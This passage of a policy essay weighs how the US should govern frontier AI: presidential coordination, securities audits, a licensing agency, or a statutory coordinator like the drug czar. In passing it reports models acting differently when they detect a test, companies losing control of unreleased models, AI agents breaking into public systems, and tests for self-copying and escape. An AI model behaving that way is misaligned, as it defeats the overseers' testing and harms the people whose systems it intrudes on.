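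Kagan argued that this made government work better. Agencies' responsibilities overlap (more than a dozen share energy policy), and a central office can resolve contradictions between their policies. It can also set priorities, because an agency that handles one risk has no reason to weigh it against risks that other agencies handle. Her main point was about what Alexander Hamilton called "energy". Large organizations tend to keep doing what they have always done, and courts had made rulemaking so laborious that agencies kept outdated policies to avoid it. She thought only the president could push the whole system in a new direction. Anyone who expects an AI regulator to keep up with AI has to explain how it would overcome these obstacles.

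Kagan also argued that presidential control makes government more accountable. Few voters can follow what happens inside an agency, but they know who the president is and can punish him or his party. A president has to think about the whole country, while a congressional committee tends to look after narrower interests. Kagan admitted that White House aides face no voters and get little public attention, but she replied that agency heads and committee chairs depend on unelected staff too.

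The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes her argument more relevant to AI. Six justices held that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will, reasoning that officials who use executive power answer to the public through him. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that the ruling likely applies to other commissions that write binding rules and bring cases. Congress could still give an AI commission powers that no czar has, but it probably could not stop the president from firing the commissioners at will.

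Kagan, however, was explaining how a president should steer agencies that already have legal powers. She wrote that presidential direction can work only where Congress has given an agency discretion, and that a president has no more right than an agency official to go beyond the statute. The FDA's tobacco rules were one of Clinton's flagship efforts, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency the power to regulate tobacco. Congress did not grant that power until it passed a tobacco law in 2009.

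She also wanted presidential control to be visible. Reagan's staff had tried to hide their influence over agencies, and she thought this left more room to favor narrow interests. She preferred Clinton's open directives. The White House's recent handling of AI often looks more like Reagan's method. Outsiders know about Sacks's role in delaying the June order mainly because people talked to reporters.

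Two other limits apply especially strongly to AI. Kagan urged presidents not to override purely scientific findings, and whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question. She also opposed presidential direction of prosecutions and had serious doubts about a president directing lawsuits against particular companies, such as Microsoft, because decisions about single firms can easily become favors or vendettas. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so almost any enforcement decision about those models would target a particular firm.

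Other scholars doubt the general theory. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argues that White House control can push aside both agency expertise and the laws Congress passed. Mashaw and Berke studied immigration policy, climate policy and the reorganization of agencies under Obama and early in Trump's first term, and they question whether presidential control is as effective or legitimate as its defenders suppose. Kagan had built part of her case on Jerry Mashaw's earlier work.

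Kagan has become warier of presidential power. In a May 2025 dissent quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), she wrote that the Court was giving Trump "the most unitary, meaning also the most subservient, administration" since Herbert Hoover's. She also joined the dissent in *Slaughter*. Her article accepted that Congress may shield some agencies from the president, so these dissents do not contradict it.

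### Audits and securities law

Kupor's claim about audits has a basis in existing law. If a company tells investors that its safeguards work while its board holds an audit that found otherwise, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholders can sue for fraud. Directors who have read the audit cannot claim they didn't know. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looks to the SEC's experience with cybersecurity for lessons on reporting AI incidents.

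Securities law has already brought some uncomfortable facts together in one document. In the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its models had behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring did not cover every deployment. It added that it might lose sight of its own processes as its model Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor who describes these warnings, thinks any policymaker is many steps behind Anthropic in understanding its technology, which also supports the case against a new regulator.

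The difficulty is that these rules are meant to protect investors. SEC chairman Paul Atkins describes the agency's task that way, and he wants the "minimum effective dose of regulation" that will get companies to disclose information material to investors, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026). A danger to other people that doesn't affect the share price may never count as material. Boards have a similar bias. Gadinis cites a July 2026 Delaware ruling that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. An audit sent to an ordinary board would therefore go to people whose legal duty is to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also weigh other people's interests.

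Securities law also covers AI companies unevenly. As of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fraud law applies to private companies when they sell shares, but they don't have to do most of the regular reporting required of public companies.

Gadinis worries mainly that companies hide their failures. In scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problems long before outsiders did. The accord doesn't fix this because the companies decide how far their own oversight extends, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*.

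In July the administration was reviewing a firmer option, a self-regulatory body to vet AI models, similar to one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed. It would be modeled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and which polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, though how the AI body would be funded was still unclear. Fortune (2026) noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. In the version that a Cato Institute (2026) analysis sketched, a federal agency would have the final say on any decision that could stop a company from deploying a model. Both Kupor's audits and the FINRA plan therefore rely on an agency with legal powers, the SEC, which exists to protect investors. Audits could stand in for an AI agency only if the harms of frontier AI reliably caused shareholder losses early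 enough for a board to act.

### The value of waiting

Biden's 2023 order illustrates Kupor's warning about static knowledge. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By late 2024, developers were getting large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation. But the order had also told the Commerce secretary to update the threshold regularly. The ability to change technical details without a new law is a common reason for giving a job to an agency. Kupor's argument therefore works better against a detailed statute than against an agency, though Kagan's point about slow rulemaking still applies.

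Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Action Plan, makes a more careful case for waiting. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would come soon but still called most proposals for governing it premature. He prefers technical defenses and private forms of governance. He worries about path dependence. Once a government builds an institution around one view of a technology, companies and officials adapt to the institution, and that view becomes hard to change.

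In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, Ball gives the example of future models that might keep learning, either by holding ever longer records of what they have seen or by changing their own weights as they work. He thinks the two would need completely different rules. A regulator built to test models before release would be poorly suited to a model whose weights kept changing afterward. Ball also expects advanced AI to transform government, and asks why anyone would want to extend its ageing institutions now.

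Ball wants to preserve what economists call option value. Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and useful information is coming, and agencies are hard to abolish. But a disaster is also hard to reverse, so waiting makes sense only if the warnings arrive in time and somebody in government receives them. Ball seems to accept part of this argument. He opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, but supports SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

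Congress could do something similar with a small body that collects information and has no licensing power. It could give the body an expiry date, as it did with the National AI Initiative. White House coordination alone remains an option only as long as companies volunteer bad news that may cost them money.

### Capture

Sacks has made the capture argument most bluntly, accusing a "doomer industrial complex" of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). Vice President Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Sacks also warned that too much pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The race argument is about how strict policy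 should be, so it applies equally to a strict czar and a strict agency.

Regulatory capture is a better reason to fear an agency specifically. Large companies can afford compliance staff and lawyers that a start-up can't, so licensing may protect them even if nobody intends it to. Regulators also have their own reasons to be slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes two Hoover Institution scholars who wrote in 2007 that a regulator unfamiliar with a technology applies old ideas to it and demands needless tests to avoid blame if something goes wrong. The article's evidence is that the FDA approves about as many new drugs a year as it did a decade ago, but that count doesn't measure how many good drugs the agency delayed or how many bad ones it stopped.

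A company would gain less from capturing a White House coordinator than from capturing a licensing agency, because a coordinator cannot grant a license or ban a rival's product. This advantage shrinks as the White House takes on more of the vetting of models. On June 2, 2026, Sacks assured worried supporters that Trump's new order could not turn into an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Six weeks later the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes licensing, argued that the order might have created one in practice. The government had evaluated models, companies had withheld them and then released them again, and outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

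Ball, who was joining OpenAI, had a similar complaint. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes his alarm at a future in which intelligence agencies use secret standards to test models the public has never heard of. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, but Ball had been arguing against premature regulation long before he joined.

White House staff can be captured too, and Sacks kept his venture partnership while he was czar. A company that wants to change an agency's draft rule usually has to file comments that its rivals can read, while it can lobby a coordinator by phone. Coordination would be less prone to capture than an agency if the White House published its tests and its reasons, but the benchmark that determines which models the June order covers is classified.

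## The case that only an agency can own the risk

Advocates of an agency ask who in government could do the work of managing frontier AI. Their argument has four steps, though most advocates state only one or two at a time.

1. Somebody has to test frontier models repeatedly, see information that companies keep secret, and be able to stop a release.
2. That takes a body that outlasts the people in it, can compel companies, and can take the blame if it fails.
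3. White House staff who only advise have none of those qualities.
4. As long as the government relies on them, nobody owns the risk.

Defenders of coordination can accept the third step, which follows from the law on White House staff. They mostly reject the second, because they think existing regulators and outside auditors can share the work.

### Testing, secrets and the power to say no

In May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a safety review before a company offered a model to a hundred million people, and for an agency that would monitor the model afterward and could recall it (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a program that gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code, which somebody else built within weeks of OpenAI letting ChatGPT use outside tools. A reviewer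 who had tested the model only in a chat window would have missed this, because the danger changed when people connected the model to other things.

The government already does this kind of work for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AI has only September's voluntary accord, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

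Testers also need to see things a company would rather not show. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, before release. Companies have not been fully open about cases where they lost control of unreleased models, according to a letter to Senate leaders signed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations. An adviser who asks about such a case learns only what the company chooses to tell him. The company may have a decent reason to hold back, since few developers would want to show unreleased work to a czar who, like Sacks, is also an investor.

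The power to stop a release matters most when a company badly needs the revenue or thinks the government's worries are foolish. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Cory Booker dismissed a six-month pause in AI development partly because no enforcement body existed.

If an adviser recommends something and a company decides, each can blame the other afterward. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that part of the job of Clayton's task force is to determine the federal government's responsibility. The government was still working this out ten years after Obama's science office took up AI.

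### Altman's testimony

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known call for an agency, which would have regulated his own company. At the same hearing, on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman said he would form an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. The agency would also set tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. He also wanted independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, to audit the results.

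Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared this to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thought an agency would be quicker and better informed than Congress. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker among the other senators who supported the idea. When Christina Montgomery of IBM said that existing regulators could handle AI in their own fields, Senator Christopher Coons answered that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed.

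Altman later changed his position. By May 2025 he was telling senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Licensing also suited OpenAI, since a company that already has lawyers and a safety team can get a license more easily. His earlier testimony therefore carries little weight as an expert endorsement.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need a licensing agency, but that one would be needed as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. That point is much closer now. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed on November 30, 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote of approaching superintelligence and wanted limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI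 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Even if all the labs agreed, someone would still have to notice if one broke the agreement.

### Senators and critics in 2025 and 2026

The two senators who led that hearing were among those there who doubted agencies. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that company scientists would "run circles" around a badly equipped regulator. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. They nonetheless introduced a bill together in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the energy secretary to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. Developers could not release a model commercially until it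 met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

Their choice of the Energy Department may explain how they got past their doubts. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and employs thousands of scientists, so the program would not have to start from nothing. The choice also shows that they are arguing for an agency with legal powers, which need not be new.

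A year later they were pressing for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter to congressional leaders: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." By then, groups of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems, which the senators thought had settled any doubt about the danger. Senator Adam Schiff drew a lesson from social media, where he thought Congress had failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company.

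Three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, made a version of the same case in November 2026, when they published the outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy made the more modest argument that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work, and that someone from outside should check it.

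Supporters of an agency agree less about other questions, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft Senate negotiators were working on in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The groups behind the ARI letter, which include Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

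When Trump said in September 2026 that he would appoint a new AI czar, Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, called the plan an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity. Gold saw little reason to expect a new adviser to change much, because the administration's usual defense was that the labs could police themselves. A czar carries out the policy of the president who picks him, and a president who doesn't want oversight is unlikely to pick someone who will insist on it.

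A week later the idea seemed to be fading. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that neither a czar nor a task force was clearly a White House priority. But Trump named Clayton within days. A post that depends so much on the president's attention in a given week is poorly suited to a permanent responsibility, although in this case his attention did return.

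Clayton's instructions also create a conflict of interest. Duster quotes Trump's announcement that the force would keep America in the lead, and someone whose first task is to win a race has a reason to play down evidence that would slow the race. Congress faced this problem in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to the commission that Graham mentioned. The SAFE AI Act would not entirely solve the problem, because it would place its regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

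### The older case against czars

Complaints about czars long predate AI policy. *The President's czars* (Sollenberger and Rozell, 2012) defines a czar as an executive branch official with significant authority over a policy area who works independently of department heads, without Senate confirmation or congressional oversight. *All the President's Czars*, a Law & Liberty review of the book, reports that the two political scientists think such officials violate the separation of powers and would abolish them. Rozell told George Mason University's magazine that czars are "a constitutional aberration".

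A congressional committee can question a confirmed official about the duties Congress gave him, but it lacks that leverage over a czar. An essay on History News Network adds that czars in the Obama White House often seemed to take over the roles of confirmed Cabinet secretaries. It cites the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s as a warning of where this can lead. NSC staff secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund.

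Members of both parties complained about White House czars when Obama took office. A Washington Post survey counted 18 new czars who needed no Senate vote, plus four whose posts dated from the previous administration, according to the Wilson Center. Senator Robert Byrd, a Democrat, warned of the "rapid and easy accumulation of power by White House staff", according to the Washington Examiner's *All the President's Czars*. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Republican, thought a confirmation hearing would have prevented the scandal that led Van Jones, Obama's green jobs adviser, to resign.

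George Shultz, who had run three Cabinet departments, points out in *The Constitution Doesn't Mention Czars* that as late as 1961 the NSC had a small staff that only coordinated. Under later presidents, the staff took on operational work that had belonged to confirmed officials. Something similar may be starting in AI, where the chief of staff has a part in designating covered frontier models.

This critique is compatible with the argument for an AI agency. Sollenberger and Rozell think czars have too much power, while people worried about frontier AI think they have too little, but a czar can have a great deal of influence inside the government and no authority over companies. Sacks delayed an executive order, but he could not have delayed the release of a model. Someone who holds both views can say that the White House has taken over decisions about AI without gaining the means to carry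 them out.

The critique fits Sacks, who closely matches the definition, better than Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed and whose testimony its committees can call for. But senators confirmed Clayton to run intelligence, before Trump gave him the AI role. Any confirmed official with duties set in law, such as a commerce or energy secretary, would meet the constitutional objection, so the remedy need not be an AI agency.

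### Agencies fail too

Blumenthal made the best objection himself. After a career in law enforcement, he told the 2023 hearing that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the FDA and the SEC. He said Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would still outmatch them unless the agencies had money and, above all, scientific expertise. That expertise is harder to hire now than it was in 2023 because AI companies pay researchers far more than the government can. An understaffed licensing agency might do harm if people took its license as proof that a model was safe.

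Agencies can decline too. CAISSI already sits inside a department, yet it has lost its permanent head and stopped publishing its findings. Supporters of a statutory agency can answer that CAISSI has no statute, and that its decline shows why an agency needs one. NAIIO is harder for them to explain, because it declined despite having a statute. But it never had any power over companies, so no company or court had reason to notice when it became less active.

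The usual reply is that an agency's failure is easier to find and repair. An agency has a legal duty, so auditors and committees can compare what it did with what it should have done, and Congress can change the law, the budget or the leadership. If a coordinator fails, it may be unclear whether he had a duty at all. This reply is sound, but it only helps if the first failure is survivable, and with the worst risks of frontier AI it might not be.

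Hawley suggested in 2023 that, instead of creating an agency, Congress let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Lawsuits also mostly come after the harm, and a company may not have enough money to pay for a very large harm. The two approaches are compatible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the draft SAFE AI Act would both subject developers to a regulator and hold them liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

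### The same president

An agency would still answer to the president, who can fire nearly all agency heads. Staff at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News found. Some critics fear that the center will soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more money. If a White House can do this to a testing center, it could presumably pressure a regulator too.

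Part of the reply depends on how Congress writes the law. At present, a company can release its model unless the government stops it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban release until the model met the criteria, so the company would have to wait if the government did nothing. A president who wanted a model released would need an official to approve it and sign the decision. He might well find one, but that official could not say afterward that the approval was only advice.

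Supporters can also point out that the White House has already moved partway toward licensing. Hashim and his colleagues think Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, a law would mostly add written criteria and an official who has to apply them.

### The years before a law passes

Supporters have the most trouble answering the objection that creating an agency takes too long. Altman asked for an agency in May 2023, and three and a half years later Congress has not created one. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and in November Senate Democrats were debating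 how to move quickly, with one senator proposing a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. Someone would have to deal with the models released in the meantime.

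Supporters reply that delay is a reason to start sooner. If Congress had passed such a law within a year of Altman's testimony, an agency with the same 18 months to prepare would have been working by November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The agency might have begun with an outdated computing threshold, but it could have changed the threshold later. To shorten the gap, the SAFE AI Act would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency halt orders almost at once.

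Few supporters of an agency want the White House to stop coordinating while Congress debates, and the Super Intelligence Force has shown that it can move faster than Congress. In early December it gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But if a company has no auditor on January 1, the force cannot fine it. Its leaders can complain to the company or take the matter to Trump. Andrew Ferguson might also be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but only as chairman of the FTC, under a law that Congress passed.

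## The case for a coordinator with powers set in law

Congress could also keep the AI coordinator in the White House and write the post into law. The coordinator would need Senate confirmation and would have a budget for staff and some say over what agencies spend on AI. The coordinator still couldn't give orders to companies. But the post would not disappear when its holder left, as David Sacks's did in March 2026, and agencies would have a legal reason to answer the coordinator's letters. Congress has already created two roughly similar offices, one for drugs and one for cybersecurity, and GAO has audited both.

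### The drug czar's budget review

Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) in 1988. Its director, usually known as the drug czar, sat in the Cabinet from 1993 to 2009, according to *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role* (Sacco and Finklea, 2021). The Senate confirmed the current director, Sara Carter, by 52 to 48 in January 2026. Her job is to coordinate 19 agencies and a $44 billion drug budget, according to *Senate Confirms Trump's Cannabis-Friendly Drug Adviser Pick* (Lange). For fiscal 2027, the office requested only $21.8 million and 72 staff (ONDCP, 2026).

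The Office of National Drug Control Policy's main tool is a yearly review of what each agency plans to spend on drug control. The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* sets out the steps.

1. By July 1, the director tells each agency which drug programs to fund in the coming budget.
2. The agency sends the director its draft drug budget when it sends the draft to its own superiors, before OMB sees it.
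3. If the draft is too low to carry out the national drug strategy, the director writes back with the amounts and programs that would make it adequate.
4. The agency head must put those amounts in the request that goes to OMB, along with a statement of what the change would do to the agency's other work.
5. The director checks the final request and tells Congress in writing whether it contains enough money. A statement that it does not is called a decertification.

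A decertification doesn't stop OMB and the president from cutting the figure afterward. It matters because Congress learns that the president's own drug adviser thinks a department is underfunding the president's strategy.

The director has stronger powers over money that Congress has already approved. An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to move more than $5 million, or more than a tenth of a program's funds, out of drug work, though it can appeal to the president. The director can also issue a "fund control notice" setting when and on what an agency spends its drug money, within the limits Congress set. Officials who ignore the notice risk suspension or dismissal, but only if their own agency head agrees. The director can also have an agency lend drug staff to another agency, up to 50 people a year from the Pentagon and 10 from any other agency.

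### The refusal of 1997

Barry McCaffrey, a retired general and Bill Clinton's drug czar, was the first to refuse to certify a budget. In September 1997 the Pentagon proposed to spend $809 million on drug control in fiscal 1999. McCaffrey asked for $141 million more, a tiny fraction of the defense budget, mostly to cut coca growing in the Andes. The Pentagon did not add it, and on November 6 he told Defense Secretary William Cohen that he would not certify the budget. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight* reported McCaffrey's claim that federal law let him direct the Pentagon's drug spending.

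Cohen called the demand excessive. McCaffrey had also given his letter to the Washington Post, and the White House spokesman said the two sides would settle the dispute "quietly" and "not in The Washington Post", according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997). McCaffrey then appealed to OMB and the president. In December the Pentagon settled on $883 million. That included about $75 million for three of the four programs he wanted, roughly half of what he had asked for.

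It is unclear how much of that money McCaffrey won. GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999) reports that the Pentagon had warned him in September that its figure was preliminary and might rise. The law at the time already required department heads to comply with the czar's recommendations before sending their budgets to OMB. Cohen did not comply, and an ordinary budget negotiation followed.

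ONDCP's threat to refuse certification had mixed results the same autumn. It wanted the health department to put at least $450 million more into drug treatment and prevention, and it drafted a letter refusing to certify the department's budget. The department then added about $192 million to its request, and ONDCP certified it a week later. Health officials told GAO that resubmitting a budget to OMB was unusual. OMB kept the new treatment money but cut other drug work at the same agency, and the final request was only about $40 million above the previous year's spending.

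GAO looked closely at four agencies that year and found that certification had not raised the proposed budgets of three. Two had lowered their requests between summer and fall, and ONDCP still certified them because it treats a range of figures as adequate.

ONDCP officials told GAO for *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) that the office had still refused to certify a budget only once, but that the power was valuable as leverage in negotiations. That may be true, since the count leaves out any agency that changed its budget to avoid a refusal. Most of the six agencies GAO questioned thought the process was at least somewhat effective at setting priorities. Five of the six also said that ONDCP's guidance alone did not set their priorities, in most cases because OMB or their own department made the decisions. Three had received the guidance after finishing their internal budgets.

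The review also depends on a written strategy. GAO's *The Office of National Drug Control Policy Should Develop Key Planning Elements* (2019) found that ONDCP published none for 2017 or 2018, when it had no confirmed director, and so could not certify budgets as the law required. ONDCP officials used other material instead, including Trump's statements as a candidate, and agencies kept spending in the meantime.

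### The cyber director's weaker version

ONCD, the cyber director's office, grew out of the loss of an ordinary White House post, the cybersecurity coordinator on the NSC staff, which national security adviser John Bolton abolished in 2018. That summer Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose members included four sitting members of Congress, to propose a national cyber strategy. In March 2020 the commission recommended a Senate-confirmed national cyber director, and Congress created the post within a year.

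The director has less power over money than the drug czar. His opinion of an agency's cyber budget doesn't bind the agency, and he can't send Congress a formal refusal of it. Much of what he can do is plan in public. In July 2023 ONCD published an implementation plan for the national cybersecurity strategy with more than 65 tasks, each assigned to an agency with a deadline. The plan was probably the office's most useful early work, and no AI czar had the staff to keep up a list like that.

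GAO has been more critical of the follow-through, finding in early 2024 that the strategy and its plan lacked measures of results and cost estimates for most of the work. The office had no confirmed director for much of 2023, and GAO considered filling the post "essential" to carrying out the strategy (Mitchell, 2023, *GAO says filling National Cyber Director post is 'essential' for implementing strategy*). GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to Sean Cairncross soon after he became director, listed three priority recommendations that the office had not yet implemented.

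ONCD's failure to get a reliable count of the government's own cyber staff shows the limits of the job, even for an office with a Senate-confirmed head and a place in the White House. GAO recommended that ONCD fix gaps in the government's data on the size and cost of its cyber workforce. ONCD replied that it depended on OMB and the federal personnel office to issue the guidance. As of April 2026, according to GAO, ONCD had not identified any steps it had taken.

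GAO nonetheless keeps proposing more work for ONCD. It wants the office to lead the government's preparations for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, according to Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025). GAO seems to think that a weak coordinator with a statute is better than none, which is reasonable for a problem spread over every agency's computers. The statute also lets an auditor check ONCD's work against its legal duties, which nobody could do for Sacks.

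### What an AI version would look like

The defense act that set up the Solarium Commission also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commission's final report, in March 2021, proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. The vice president would chair it, and an assistant to the president would run it day to day. The council would write a national technology strategy and settle conflicts among security, economic and scientific goals, which separate White House bodies were handling.

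The council proposed by the AI commission would have drawn its influence mostly from the vice president's rank. The commission was mainly concerned with staying ahead of China, and less with controlling the dangers of the most capable models. Joe Biden did not set up the council, but the AI Council he created in 2023 did some of the same coordinating under an executive order, which Trump revoked. The Solarium Commission included members of Congress who could put its proposal into a defense bill themselves, while no sitting member of Congress served on the AI commission. This may partly explain why the AI commission's proposal never got as far.

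The best-known AI bills of 2025 and 2026, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the SAFE AI Act, give the work to departments rather than the White House.

If Congress instead gave an AI director all of the drug czar's powers, the clearest beneficiary would be Commerce's testing center for frontier models. The director would review Commerce's draft budget each summer, and if it underfunded the center, Commerce would have to send the director's figure to OMB. Commerce would also need the director's consent before asking Congress to move large sums out of the center's work. The director could borrow up to ten specialists from each of several agencies and send them to the center for a year. This would help the center, which has lost its permanent head and gone quiet.

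The director would first need a definition of AI spending. Drug control agencies must calculate how much of a mixed program counts as drug control, and in 2011 ONDCP was still leaving some programs out of its budget because they had no acceptable way to make that estimate. Defining AI spending would be harder, because the Pentagon might count every contract for an AI tool, and a director who cared about safety would have to separate the money for testing models from the much larger sums for buying them.

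A bigger difference is what the agencies can do with the money. The Drug Enforcement Administration can arrest traffickers and customs officers can search ships, so ONDCP doesn't need such powers itself. An AI director would steer agencies that mostly lack any power to inspect a frontier developer or hold back a model. A bigger budget would let the center at Commerce test more of the models that companies choose to submit, but it would not affect companies that submit none.

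### Clayton's two jobs

Jay Clayton comes closer to this middle position than any earlier AI czar because he already holds a statutory post, director of national intelligence. Congress created the post in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to coordinate agencies that had not shared what they knew. Curi reports that he is expected to bring cohesion to the Super Intelligence Force, as he does with the intelligence agencies.

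The comparison leaves out how he gets the intelligence agencies to work together. The 2004 act lets him determine the budget of the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most of their work, whereas the drug czar can only object to a budget. The act gives him no such power over the Treasury or Commerce, and Commerce is where the administration runs its voluntary reviews of new models. Curi's sources say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put top models through those reviews.

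For intelligence, Clayton's office meets five of the six tests for owning a risk and partly meets the other. Much less of this carries over to AI.

| Test | As intelligence director | As AI czar |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate in law | Yes, for intelligence | None; a presidential announcement and a charter |
| Power to compel | Over intelligence agencies; none over AI companies | None of its own |
| Own staff and money | Yes | Can borrow intelligence staff for work that counts as intelligence |
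| Continuity | The office outlasts him | The next intelligence director need not inherit the role |
| Answerability | Senate-confirmed; answers to the intelligence committees, often in closed session | Committees can ask about AI, but senators did not confirm him for it |
| A named person responsible | Yes | Partly; Trump named him, but to coordinate and report, with three other leaders |

The borrowed staff may matter most. According to Horizon, a national security memorandum from June 2026 already assigns the intelligence director to set priorities for collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, so his analysts can legitimately follow what Chinese laboratories are building. He also has some influence over the National Security Agency, which depends heavily on the intelligence budget and decides which models the June order covers.

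Intelligence agencies work under legal limits on gathering information about Americans, and those limits protect American companies too. Congress also appropriates intelligence money for intelligence work, so Clayton cannot simply assign his staff to inspect Anthropic. Some companies are already uneasy about how close the spy agencies are to this work. OpenAI and others argued over the summer that a civilian agency should test the models.

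The 2004 act keeps the intelligence director out of the Executive Office of the President, and the drug office's statute bars its director from holding any other federal post. Neither rule stops Clayton, the intelligence director, from chairing a White House task force. But if Congress applied the drug office's rule to an AI coordinator, Clayton would have to choose between his two jobs, and the coordinator would no longer have the intelligence director's staff and budget.

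### Too weak, or one more layer

People who want an agency object that this option would give legal force to a coordinator's relations with other agencies, when the missing power is over companies. They can point to the Office of National Drug Control Policy, which published no strategy in 2018. Almost 70,000 Americans died of overdoses that year, and few people would have thought of the drug czar as the official responsible. A strategy might not have saved many of them. But an office can have a statute, a confirmed director and a hand in the budget without anyone thinking it is responsible for the problem, and with AI the existence of such an office could give Congress an excuse not to create an agency.

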